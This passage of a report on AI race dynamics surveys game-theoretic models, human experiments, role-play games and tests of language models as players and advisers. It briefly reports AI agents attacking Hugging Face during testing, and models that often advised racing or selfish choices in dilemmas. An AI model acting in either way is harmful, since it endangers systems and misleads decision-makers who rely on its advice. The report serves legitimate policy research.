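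Armstrong and colleagues' race with two ignorant teams can be extended to show when this happens. Suppose a breakthrough gives both teams 0.1 of safety without slowing them down. Each will cut its own precautions from 0.75 to 0.65 to go faster, so the risk stays at 25 percent. If the breakthrough gives them 0.8, the risk falls to 20 percent, because even a team that drops all its own precautions has more safety than before. If the breakthrough instead reduces the speed lost per unit of safety by 10 percent, the teams add precautions until they are giving up as much speed as before, and the risk falls to 17 percent. The effect therefore depends on the kind of breakthrough as well as its size.

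Modeling Cooperation describes a similar limit, called the performance boundary. A company already building the most powerful system it can cannot turn extra safety into extra speed, so any safety advance lowers the risk. Small advances may therefore help most with the most reckless companies and least with those holding back for safety. Very large advances help with both. An advance can raise the total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice.

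*Notes on risk compensation* argues that even a firm with no rivals may respond to better safety by taking more risk, but leaves open whether this effect, known as risk compensation, is large or small in AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models subsidies for safety-conscious developers and finds that they reliably improve safety only if those developers are much more careful than their competitors.

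### When careless behavior spreads

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models which behavior spreads when developers copy whoever is doing best. Pairs of developers from a simulated population of 100 race to complete a fixed number of steps. Each step brings a small income, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions. Unsafe developers skip them and work *v* times as fast, but with probability *r* a setback wipes out everything they have earned. Regulators may also catch an unsafe developer, which then earns nothing for that step.

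When the finish is near, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. If two safe developers share the prize and each share counts as 1, the average payoffs per step are roughly these:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe developer gets** | 1 | 0 |
| **Unsafe developer gets** | 2*v*(1 − *r*) | *v*(1 − *r*) |

A population of safe developers earns more than a population of unsafe ones when 1 is greater than *v*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1 − 1/*v*. But safe behavior spreads only if it earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. That requires 1 + 0 to be greater than 3*v*(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1 − 1/(3*v*). If unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent, and they create three zones:

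- **Above 78 percent**, developers choose safety without being told to, so regulation adds little.
- **Between 33 and 78 percent**, developers would be better off if all of them were safe, yet unsafe behavior spreads. Regulation helps here.
- **Below 33 percent**, developers gain more from speed than they lose from setbacks. Regulation that slows them down makes them worse off.

The middle zone contains both games from the start of this report. At a 60 percent risk, an unsafe developer gets 1.2 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. At 70 percent, it gets 0.9 and 0.45, and the game becomes a stag hunt. Safety still doesn't spread at 70 percent, because a developer would need to be more than half sure that its rival was safe before choosing safety itself.

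Han and colleagues also included developers that start out safe and then copy their rival's last move. Adding them doesn't change the outcome when the finish is near. Catching unsafe developers doesn't change it either if they lose only the income from ordinary steps and can still win the prize. A regulator would have to control their speed or take away the prize. With more than two developers in each race, the middle zone grows and the top one disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to beat all the safe ones.

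If the finish is far away, ordinary income matters most, and developers may be more careful than is good for them. Using the paper's figures of 4 for income per step and 1 for the cost of precautions, suppose there is a 30 percent risk of a setback and a 50 percent chance of detection. Each developer then earns about 1 per step if everyone is safe and about 1.05 if everyone is unsafe. But a lone unsafe developer among safe ones earns only 0.84, so nobody switches. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking in a long race.

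That conclusion depends on measuring social welfare as the developers' average payoff. One extension spreads the harm from a setback among all the racers, but nobody outside the race loses anything. Suppose each setback also harmed outsiders by nine times what a safe developer earns. With *v* = 1.5, the risk below which speed is worthwhile in a short race would then fall from 33 percent to about 5 percent. The model therefore gives a reason to be careful with rules for products that mainly endanger their makers, but is a much weaker argument against regulating systems that could harm everyone.

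### Which assumptions matter

All these models assume that precautions slow a developer down, usually by a fixed amount. But competition encourages safety work that improves the product, so the models apply mainly to precautions that customers don't notice.

Assuming a single winner can make the models overstate the risk in one way and understate it in another. Several AI companies can make money at once, and coming second is less bad than the models assume if the runner-up keeps its customers. That amounts to lower enmity, which never raises the risk in Armstrong's or Emery-Xu's model. But several companies can also release dangerous systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues tested a version in which the loser's precautions matter too. Their formula implies that if both sides' precautions matter equally, the 25 percent risk in the first example rises to 63 percent, because each side bears less of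 the harm from its own carelessness.

The developers in these models also can't negotiate. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could move the teams away from the dangerous equilibrium. In the two-team example, both teams would want one because each would gain from complete safety, but the model can't show whether they would keep it.

The result about information depends most on the assumption that each team chooses its safety level only once. Under that assumption, a team that learns its rival is close can only respond by cutting its precautions. If teams can change speed later, the same knowledge lets them notice when a rival breaks an agreement and respond before it gets far ahead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms can speed up or pause at any time, hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain.

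## Models in which self-interest supports restraint

Fudenberg and Koh work out when two self-interested firms will hold back from racing because each knows that if it races, the other can respond by racing too.

### Two firms that can change speed

Their model has five parts:

- At every moment, each firm picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed.
- Safety, meaning alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. The firms can't hurry it.
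- There is no danger while the more capable firm stays at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time. Its probability per unit of time is called the hazard, *λ*, and may rise as capability gets further ahead.
- A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm's profit grows at *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's, where *α* is larger than *β*.
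- Firms discount future profits at a rate *r*.

Pacing here means developing at speed *g*, so that capability and safety advance together.

Suppose that time is measured in years, *g* = 0.5, *α* − *β* = 0.10, *r* = 0.15 and the hazard *λ* is constant above the safety level. Two tied firms start at that level. If both pace forever, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10 times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so each firm is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + *λ*) times its current annual profit. This multiple is also 10 when *λ* is 0.05, or about 5 percent a year. It rises to 12.5 when *λ* is 0.03 and falls to 7.7 when *λ* is 0.08.

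The break-even hazard equals the growth that the firms give up together by pacing, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that speeds up alone gains more than this, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival isn't speeding up at its expense. If *α* is 0.20 and *β* is 0.10, the individual gain is 10 percent a year. The next table shows what each firm would be worth, in years of current profit, if it had to make a single, permanent choice between pacing and racing.

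| Hazard | Both pace | One races alone | Its rival paces alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10 | 33.3 | 5.6 | 12.5 |
| 8% | 10 | 12.5 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
| 15% | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 5.0 |

At 3 percent, both firms prefer the race. At 8 percent, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off if both paced, but either gains by racing alone. At 15 percent, they are in a stag hunt.

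### The three ranges of hazard

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can revise their choices, which changes the result at 8 percent. If one firm speeds up, the other sees it at once and races too. The firm that sped up first then gets about 7.7 instead of 12.5, which is less than the 10 it was getting by pacing.

They compare two complete plans. Under the racing plan, a firm goes at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing plan, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may first race further ahead but then slows or stops and waits. Tied firms race up to the safety level and pace along it. If they are already above it, they stop until safety catches up, unless it is too far behind. Which plans are equilibria depends on the hazard:

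- **Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)**, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing from a tie at the safety level is not.
- **From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α***, both plans are equilibria.
- **Above (1 − *g*)*α***, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in every situation is not.

In the example, the cutoffs are 5 and 10 percent a year. When the hazard rises with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give joint racing the same value.

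The middle range is (1 − *g*)*β* wide, so it depends on how much profit the firms take from each other and would disappear if a firm's progress did its rival no harm. If faster safety research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2 and 4 percent, because firms would give up less growth by pacing. A safety advance therefore makes restraint easier in this model, whereas in the models of risk compensation, competition can cancel its benefit. But in a version of this model where the hazard rises steadily with distance, even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out a race.

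### Why a higher joint payoff is not enough

At a hazard of 8 percent, the two firms may race forever even though both know that each would be better off if both paced. The hazard depends only on the firm that is ahead, so if the firms are tied and one slows down alone, it loses profit without making anyone safer. Only a leader can reduce the danger by itself, and only until its rival catches up. If the hazard is above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for that brief reduction in danger even if its rival never slowed down.

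In the middle range, a firm needs a reason to expect that its rival will slow down too. Under the pacing plan, the rival may keep racing while the leader waits, but it must slow down once it has caught up. If Anthropic was ahead when it announced its six-week delay, joint pacing was still possible even if competitors worked through those weeks. If they had caught up and kept racing, the delay would have left Anthropic worse off. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down for a rival that keeps racing after catching up ends up 1.5 percent worse off than if it had never slowed.

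Firms can also get too far ahead of safety for a pause to be in their interest. In the example with an 8 percent hazard, tied firms already above the safety level will stop for up to 2.3 years while safety catches up. If catching up would take longer, they race forever, because they would lose too much growth and face danger throughout the pause. Firms with these payoffs would not accept the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks safety requires.

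Self-interest also does not lead to a level of danger that the public would accept. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years is 33 percent, yet both firms race because they count only their lost profits. Cooperation can be dangerous too. Fudenberg and Koh find that when *r* + *λ* is less than *α*, there is an equilibrium in which the firms take turns racing ahead of safety and both earn more than they would by pacing.

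### Hidden progress

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm sees its rival's capability immediately. In practice, AI companies use new systems internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, *L*, between building a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to affect profits and danger.

A firm that breaks away from pacing can now race unseen for a time *L*. By the time its rival responds, it has a lead of (1 − *g*)*L*, and it keeps that lead through the race that follows. A longer lag therefore makes cheating pay better:

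- Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough for pacing to last.
- In the middle range, pacing can last only if the lag is no longer than a limit, *L*\*.
- Above the upper cutoff, pacing can last with any lag, because racing wouldn't pay even if the rival never responded.

Once there is a lag, joint racing also remains an equilibrium however high the hazard, so even extreme danger doesn't guarantee restraint between firms that expect each other to race.

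With the example's numbers, the limit is 8.2 years at a hazard of 8 percent, 2.1 years at 6 percent and one year at 5.5 percent. A few months of secrecy would therefore matter only when the firms were nearly indifferent between pacing and racing. But those numbers assume mild rivalry, in which a year of racing by one firm cuts the other's profit by about 10 percent. If it cut that profit by 86 percent instead (*β* = 2 and *α* = 2.1), the values of joint pacing and joint racing would stay the same, but the limit at a 6 percent hazard would fall from 2.1 years to five weeks. Ordinary periods of internal use before release would exceed that limit.

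Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the lag with an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access to the company as an employee. Their model may understate the need for one because they treat undeployed systems as harmless, whereas the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

### When a state would choose a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask whether a moratorium on superintelligence could serve each state's own interest. Their preprint, which has not gone through peer review, models two states that each choose once between pausing and racing. Four quantities determine the outcome:

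- **The capability gap, *Δ***, is the frontrunner's lead over the laggard.
- **The winner's advantage, *W***, runs from 0 to 1. A safe winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C***, falls on both states. At *C* = 3, losing control is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- **Uncertainty, *σ***, sets how much luck matters. If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)).

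A state that pauses takes full precautions, so its system is safe if it wins. A state that races gains speed equal to 0.15 on the scale of the capability gap, but has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

Suppose two equal states have *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and *C* = 3. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.50 to each. If one races alone, its chance of winning rises to 82 percent, but a win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15 × 3 = 0.40, so racing is worth 0.33. If both race, each gets about −0.03, and a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.19. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. Pausing is the better choice only if a state believes its rival is at least 48 percent likely to pause.

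For a state with an even chance of winning, the appendix gives two thresholds. With *B* = 0.15/*σ*, the state pauses alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−*B*)) × 0.5 − 1,

and pauses even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(*B*) − 1) × 0.5 − 1.

Here, equal states both race if *C* is below 1.6, face a stag hunt if it is between 1.6 and 8.9, and both pause if it is above 8.9.

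The fourth situation, in which only the laggard races, requires a larger gap. At *Δ* = 0.2, it occurs when *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6. Racing alone raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, which is worth the danger to a state that would otherwise probably lose. The frontrunner still wins 62 percent of the time with full precautions, so it prefers to keep them. A comfortable lead can therefore make the frontrunner careful, but the race remains unsafe because the laggard still races.

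### The assumed 15 percent risk

Roussel and colleagues base the 15 percent on surveys of researchers, whose typical estimate of the risk of extinction is around 5 percent. They choose a higher figure because it also covers outcomes such as a permanent loss of control. In the largest survey, of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording of the question. The median answer was therefore about 10 percent or lower. The surveys also didn't cover the risk from a state that had raced to build superintelligence, which might be higher than the risk from AI development in general.

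In the model, a racing state gains speed by cutting precautions, which also raises the risk, so changing the risk changes the speed gained too. The table separates the two effects for equal states and includes cases with a smaller prize and a more uncertain race for comparison.

| What changes | *C* needed to pause with a pausing rival | *C* needed to pause against a racing rival |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
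| Risk of 5%, with less speed gained | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk of 5%, with the same speed gained | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| Risk of 30%, with more speed gained | 0.6 | 21.3 |
| Risk of 30%, with the same speed gained | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Uncertainty of 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

If the risk is 5 percent and racing still brings the same speed, a state will join a pause only if it thinks loss of control is about seven times as bad as a safe win is good. A government that pictures loss of control as extinction may well think so, while one that pictures a serious but recoverable accident probably won't. The 15 percent assumption therefore matters most for governments that worry about loss of control but don't see it as extreme.

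A larger problem is that the model treats a moratorium more like a delay than a lasting ban. States that pause still compete for superintelligence, and one of them still wins it safely, so a joint pause is worth 0.50 to each. In the worked example, a state would prefer racing alone to any ban worth less than 0.33 to it.

Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always builds it. In practice, *σ* measures luck, much as decisiveness does in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Both models suggest that a greater role for luck discourages cutting corners.

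### Would states race if they trusted each other?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. The paper argues that these assumptions make the race too dangerous to want, for three reasons.

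The first is war. To defeat a nuclear power, a weapon must be able to stop it from retaliating. A rival that saw such a weapon coming might attack the data centers before the project was finished. It would hold back if it didn't understand the threat, but then there would be no race. It would also hold back if it didn't know about the project, which is unlikely at that scale, or if it expected to win, which requires a dangerously close race. Better security doesn't remove the problem, because a rival that can no longer keep up by stealing the technology has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

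The second risk is loss of control. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap, which also leaves engineers the least time to work out how to control the system. The third risk is tyranny at home, because the few people in command of a machine that could defeat every foreign army would also have power over their own country.

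Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt, because neither state would want to build superintelligence if it believed the other wasn't building it. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraint alone (their table fits their description only if the second player's payoff comes first). With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for a state that sees more than about an 11 percent chance that its rival will also hold back. They infer that inspections could be far from perfect and still support restraint.

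The strongest objection is that the game is a stag hunt but the payoff of 0 for restraint alone is too high. If the winner gains total military dominance, the state that held back loses everything, so restraint alone should be far worse than a joint race. Changing the 0 to −100 raises from 11 to 93 percent the confidence a state needs that the other will hold back. Supporters of racing make the same argument. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes their view, quotes one of them: "They win and you lose." On this view, the losing state would have no time to build a system in retaliation.

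Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this reply. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build, even though it is 80 percent confident that China will hold back. A state in that position holds back only if it thinks its rival's chance of cheating is lower than its own chance of losing control.

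They can answer that the example leaves out war and assumes that America would win. A separate 15 percent risk of a ruinous war would raise the danger of racing to about 24 percent, enough to make restraint the better choice. But nobody knows these probabilities, and small changes in them reverse the result.

The assumption that states want only security matters just as much. A state that also wants dominance, or the wealth that superintelligence might bring, gains something by racing against a restrained rival. If that gain is large enough, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

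### What decides which models apply

Models of both kinds can describe the same rivals under different conditions. Roussel and colleagues credit Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, with combining the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt in one model. The model accounts for states' beliefs about costs and timing, and for the returns they earn along the way. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that adding risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

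Whether firms race depends more on perceived risk than on actual risk, and the less worried firm has the most influence. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm that estimates the hazard at 3 percent will race, and a tied rival that estimates it at 12 percent will race too, because it can't lower the danger by slowing down alone. Evidence of the hazard would therefore not slow the race if it convinced only the firms that were already worried.

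Visibility helps only if a party that sees a rival abandon restraint still has time to respond. Compliance checks therefore have to detect cheating before the cheater can build a lasting lead.

How quickly a breach must be detected depends on what the winner stands to gain. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that falls behind keeps earning and can catch up. AI companies have been in roughly that position so far, which gives them time to punish a breach. Between states, a decisive military advantage would leave the loser no chance to catch up or retaliate. Katzke and Futerman's argument that states should fear racing depends on that advantage, but the same advantage would make it ruinous to trust a rival that cheats. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that the winner probably wouldn't gain such an advantage, states have less to fear from cheating, and a moratorium could survive with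 weaker inspections.

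## Experiments and simulated races

The models described so far assume that players work out their own interests and act on them. Researchers can test whether people do this by paying them to play a simplified race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) based their experiment on the race that Han and colleagues had modeled earlier. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 finished.

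The volunteers played in pairs. Each took the role of a company seeking "technological supremacy" and in every round chose Safe or Unsafe development, at the same time as the rival. A Safe choice moved the company forward by one step and an Unsafe choice by one and a half. Each round also paid a few points:

| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays Safe** | 1 | 0.6 |
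| **Player plays Unsafe** | 2.4 | 2 |

Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 points each. From the fifth round on, every round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew when it would end.

A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10, 60 or 90 percent. At the 60 percent level, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback. The loser faced no such risk.

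The next table shows what different choices were worth in a race of exactly nine rounds, calculated from the rules, and how often people played Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | One Unsafe move against a rival who is always Safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points each | 61 each | 109 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 each | 27 each | 103 | 56% |
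| 90% | 59 each | 7 each | 99 | 56% |

At the two higher levels, the players did far better if both stayed Safe than if both raced throughout, but either could win the whole prize with a single Unsafe move if the other never responded. At the 10 percent level, they had little reason to avoid a joint race.

### More danger, the same behavior

Before collecting any data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered a prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent. They found no clear difference. Players chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at 60 percent risk and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent, although a joint race was worth only a quarter as much at 90 percent. They also asked each player to pick one of six gambles, from a sure payment to a very risky bet, and expected the choice to predict Unsafe play, but it didn't.

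The researchers added the 10 percent level after seeing these results. Unsafe play was more common there, but the difference was barely statistically significant, and the groups differed in other ways. About 69 percent of the players at the 10 percent level were South African, compared with 23 percent at the 60 percent level. An analysis that adjusts for nationality, sex, age and attitude to risk finds no clear difference between any of the levels.

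This is slight evidence against the hope that developers will become careful once carelessness costs them enough. Askell and colleagues argued that liability could make a company pay for more of the harm it does. In this game, players already bore a large private cost at the 60 percent level, and raising that cost by half had no visible effect. But the players had no way to agree on restraint, and a higher cost might matter more if they could.

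### What the rival did last

The data did not support Fernández Domingos and Han's predictions, so they searched it for other patterns. Such exploratory findings are weaker evidence, because anyone who checks enough patterns will find some by chance.

The clearest pattern was that players copied their rivals, which fits the logic of a stag hunt. When a player had just chosen Safe in a roughly level race, the odds that they would choose Unsafe in the next round were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe instead of Safe. That would raise an even chance to about 65 percent.

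First moves mattered less. People who opened with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later, but this result falls just short of statistical significance in the fullest version of the analysis.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This effect is just statistically significant at the usual 5% level in one version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048), but not in another that leaves out the first move (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those who were ahead slightly more likely to choose it again.

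A player's position also results from that player's own earlier choices, so these comparisons can't show that falling behind causes players to cut corners. An experiment that randomly gave some players a head start could test this. For now, the evidence that people match a rival's recklessness is much stronger than the evidence that they cut corners because they have fallen behind.

### When everyone loses together

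A setback in that race hurt only the winner, but a loss of control over advanced AI would hurt everyone. The closest experiments on a shared danger come from climate change research.

The best-known experiment is by Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game, describes the rules. Players in groups of six each started with €40. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If the fund fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

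Splitting the target equally took €20 from each player and left each with €20. If nobody paid, a player could expect to keep €36 at a 10 percent risk, €20 at 50 percent and €4 at 90 percent. Ten groups played at each risk level. None reached the target at 10 percent, one did at 50 percent and five did at 90 percent.

At 10 percent, the players were better off taking the risk, so the failures there don't indicate a breakdown in cooperation. The failures at 90 percent are more troubling, because half the groups failed even though everyone knew the size of the danger and the cost of avoiding it, and success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* notes that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so their players had paid most of the cost and still faced the risk of catastrophe.

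The level of danger mattered in Milinski's game, unlike in the AI race. One likely reason is that players couldn't escape the danger by getting ahead of the others.

Talking also seems to help. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. The messages helped cooperative players keep paying even when the group had fallen behind its target, but had no effect on committed free riders. If AI developers behave similarly, talks would help companies that already want to slow down stay committed to it, but would not persuade a rival that doesn't.

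### A cliff in the fog

Milinski's players knew that €120 would protect them. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when people don't know exactly where the threshold for catastrophe lies. When groups of students knew the threshold exactly, they nearly always stayed on the safe side of it. When they knew only that it lay within a range, cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do had no such effect.

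A change to Milinski's game shows why. Suppose that the target could be anywhere from €60 to €180, with every amount equally likely, and that missing it brings a 90 percent chance of losing everything:

- If all six players pay €20, the fund holds €120 and has an even chance of being enough. Each player can expect to end up with €11.
- If one of them pays nothing, the chance that the fund is enough falls only to one in three, and that player still has the full €40 to keep. The expected result for the free rider is €16.
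- If nobody pays, each can expect €4.

Uncertainty about the threshold turns the game from a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by leaving the cost to the others but all of them lose if everyone does so. With a known target of €120, a player who stopped paying would have made failure certain and could have expected €4 instead of €20.

AI developers are in the uncertain version of this game. Nobody knows how much warning there would be before people lost control of a system, or at what level of capability that would happen. A company considering one more training run can conclude, often correctly, that this run is unlikely to reach that level. Its rivals can conclude the same before each of their own runs.

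In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep pace with each other at the limit of safety because they know where that limit is. An agreement can set a clear limit, such as a cap on training compute, but this doesn't reproduce the certainty in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. A developer that slightly exceeded the cap would probably cause no disaster, so the agreement would need penalties to provide the incentive that fear of crossing the threshold gave the students in the experiment. The experiment's results also suggest that research into where loss of control becomes likely could do more for cooperation than further proof of how bad it would be.

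The comparison with climate change may even understate how hard it is to restrain an AI race. In these games, the other players can cover the shortfall when one pays too little, but if a single developer builds a system that nobody can control, the restraint of all the others doesn't make up for it.

### Language models as players

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so AI models are an appealing substitute. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race experiment with large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The team included Fernández Domingos and Han.

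The team first checked whether a model understood the game. They put 685 questions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small Chinese model:

| What the model had to do | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Look up the payoff for one round | 100% |
| Recall a rule | 97% |
| Work out the result of a finished race | 53% |
| Reconstruct the current state of the race | 37% |
| Update the state after a move | 22% |
| Calculate an expected payoff | 17% |

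The model could recite the rules, but it mostly couldn't keep track of the race or judge the value of a choice. Its moves also depended on wording that shouldn't have mattered. In one test, the team replaced Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q. The story around the game changed how the model played when P stood for Safe, but not when Q did.

Pham and colleagues report these checks for only that one model, and larger and newer models may well understand the game better. The team compared seven of those models with the human players, and they still played differently from people in ways that may not show up in an average. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, chose it 54 percent of the time, GPT-5-nano 17 percent, and one of the Gemini models 83 percent.

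GPT-5.4-nano matched the human average but chose its moves differently. The team trained a program to predict each player's next move, and the rival's last move supplied 48 percent of the predictive weight for people but only 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. A researcher who used it in place of volunteers would have got the right average but missed the most important finding of the human experiment.

People also varied much more than the models did. The team sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. The human players' races covered all eleven, while Claude Opus 5's fell into only two. People's taste for gambles barely predicted how they played, but a sentence in the prompt telling a model how much risk it liked could raise its Unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points. Because such a model is following an instruction, its play is not independent evidence of how a cautious or reckless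 person would behave.

### Advice from a machine

Model play is more informative about what the models themselves will do, for example when an official asks one for advice. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,535 invented dilemmas. In one, a defense minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or accelerate, while a rival state makes the same choice. In another, an AI company can finish its safety work or rush its product out before a competitor. Each of the fifteen models tested advised both sides on which action to take.

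The models picked the action that was best for the two sides together in 61 percent of all cases. In the 490 dilemmas built as prisoner's dilemmas, the type that Cobben and colleagues match to races for capability, the figure was 47 percent, and it ranged across models from 2 percent for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast to 98 percent for Claude Opus 4.5. In the weapons dilemma, Grok advised the minister to accelerate and Claude advised a limit. Two governments that relied on different models could get opposite advice about the same crisis. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may advise differently.

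Much of the models' restraint came from the context they were given. When they saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with no mention of weapons or patients, they chose the selfish option about 91 percent of the time. Real decisions come with context, but an adviser could be asked to leave it out.

The team then added a sentence or two to each dilemma to see what would improve the advice. The biggest gain, 31 percentage points, came from telling the model that a trusted mediator recommended the cooperative action. Since that sentence gave the model the answer, the gain reflects the model's deference more than the effect of mediation. A binding contract added only 3 points. It bound only the other side, so the temptation to race remained.

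In dilemmas modeled on the game of chicken, where the worst outcome is a crash in which neither side backs down, such contracts raised the share of crashes from 6 to 38 percent. Each side heard that the other was bound to give way, so both pressed on. A one-sided promise can therefore be worse than none if each party believes the other has made it.

### Playing the decision-makers

Role-play exercises are less controlled than experiments but more realistic. In *Intelligence Rising*, a training game for present and future decision-makers, teams act as governments and technology companies and steer AI development over several imagined years. They can talk, bargain, deceive each other and sign agreements, none of which was possible in the online race.

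Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, drew on the experience of people who ran 43 AI race simulation games over four years. Races between teams repeatedly made the simulated world less stable. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to keep them robust. Companies' interests clashed with those of their governments. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

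These are the impressions of facilitators, who also decide during play what happens next. If they believe that races are dangerous, their games will tend to support that belief. The most useful observation may be that people who could negotiate freely did try to make agreements, because the designers couldn't write that into the rules. How long such agreements would last in reality depends on penalties and inspections that a game can only simulate.

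### From volunteers to heads of state

The prize in the online race was worth £2, whereas the chief executive of a frontier developer is competing for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and a head of state may believe that national survival is at stake. With more to win and more to lose, people could become more aggressive or more careful. None of these experiments varied the stakes enough to tell which.

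The players differ from leaders too. Those in the online race were 28 years old on average, and most had probably never run anything like an AI company. Executives have advisers, investors and boards. They also reached their positions by competing, which might make them more willing to race than a student. But leaders know their rivals personally and expect to deal with them for years, whereas the volunteers met a stranger once, for about 20 minutes.

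The experiment's invented rules may be its most important limitation. Every player in the online race knew the exact risk and saw each of the rival's moves, whereas real developers disagree about whether there is a serious risk at all and can hide their work for months. The labels may also have influenced the result, since a button marked UNSAFE discourages some people from pressing it, while talk of "technological supremacy" encourages others to do so.

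So the 56 percent figure can't be used to predict how often a real company will cut corners, but an experiment can test a general claim about people. The volunteers chose Safe more than 40 percent of the time when a single Unsafe move could have won them the prize, which is a counterexample to the claim that rivals will always race when it pays. Half of Milinski's groups at the highest risk are counterexamples to the claim that a known, shared danger is enough to make people cooperate.

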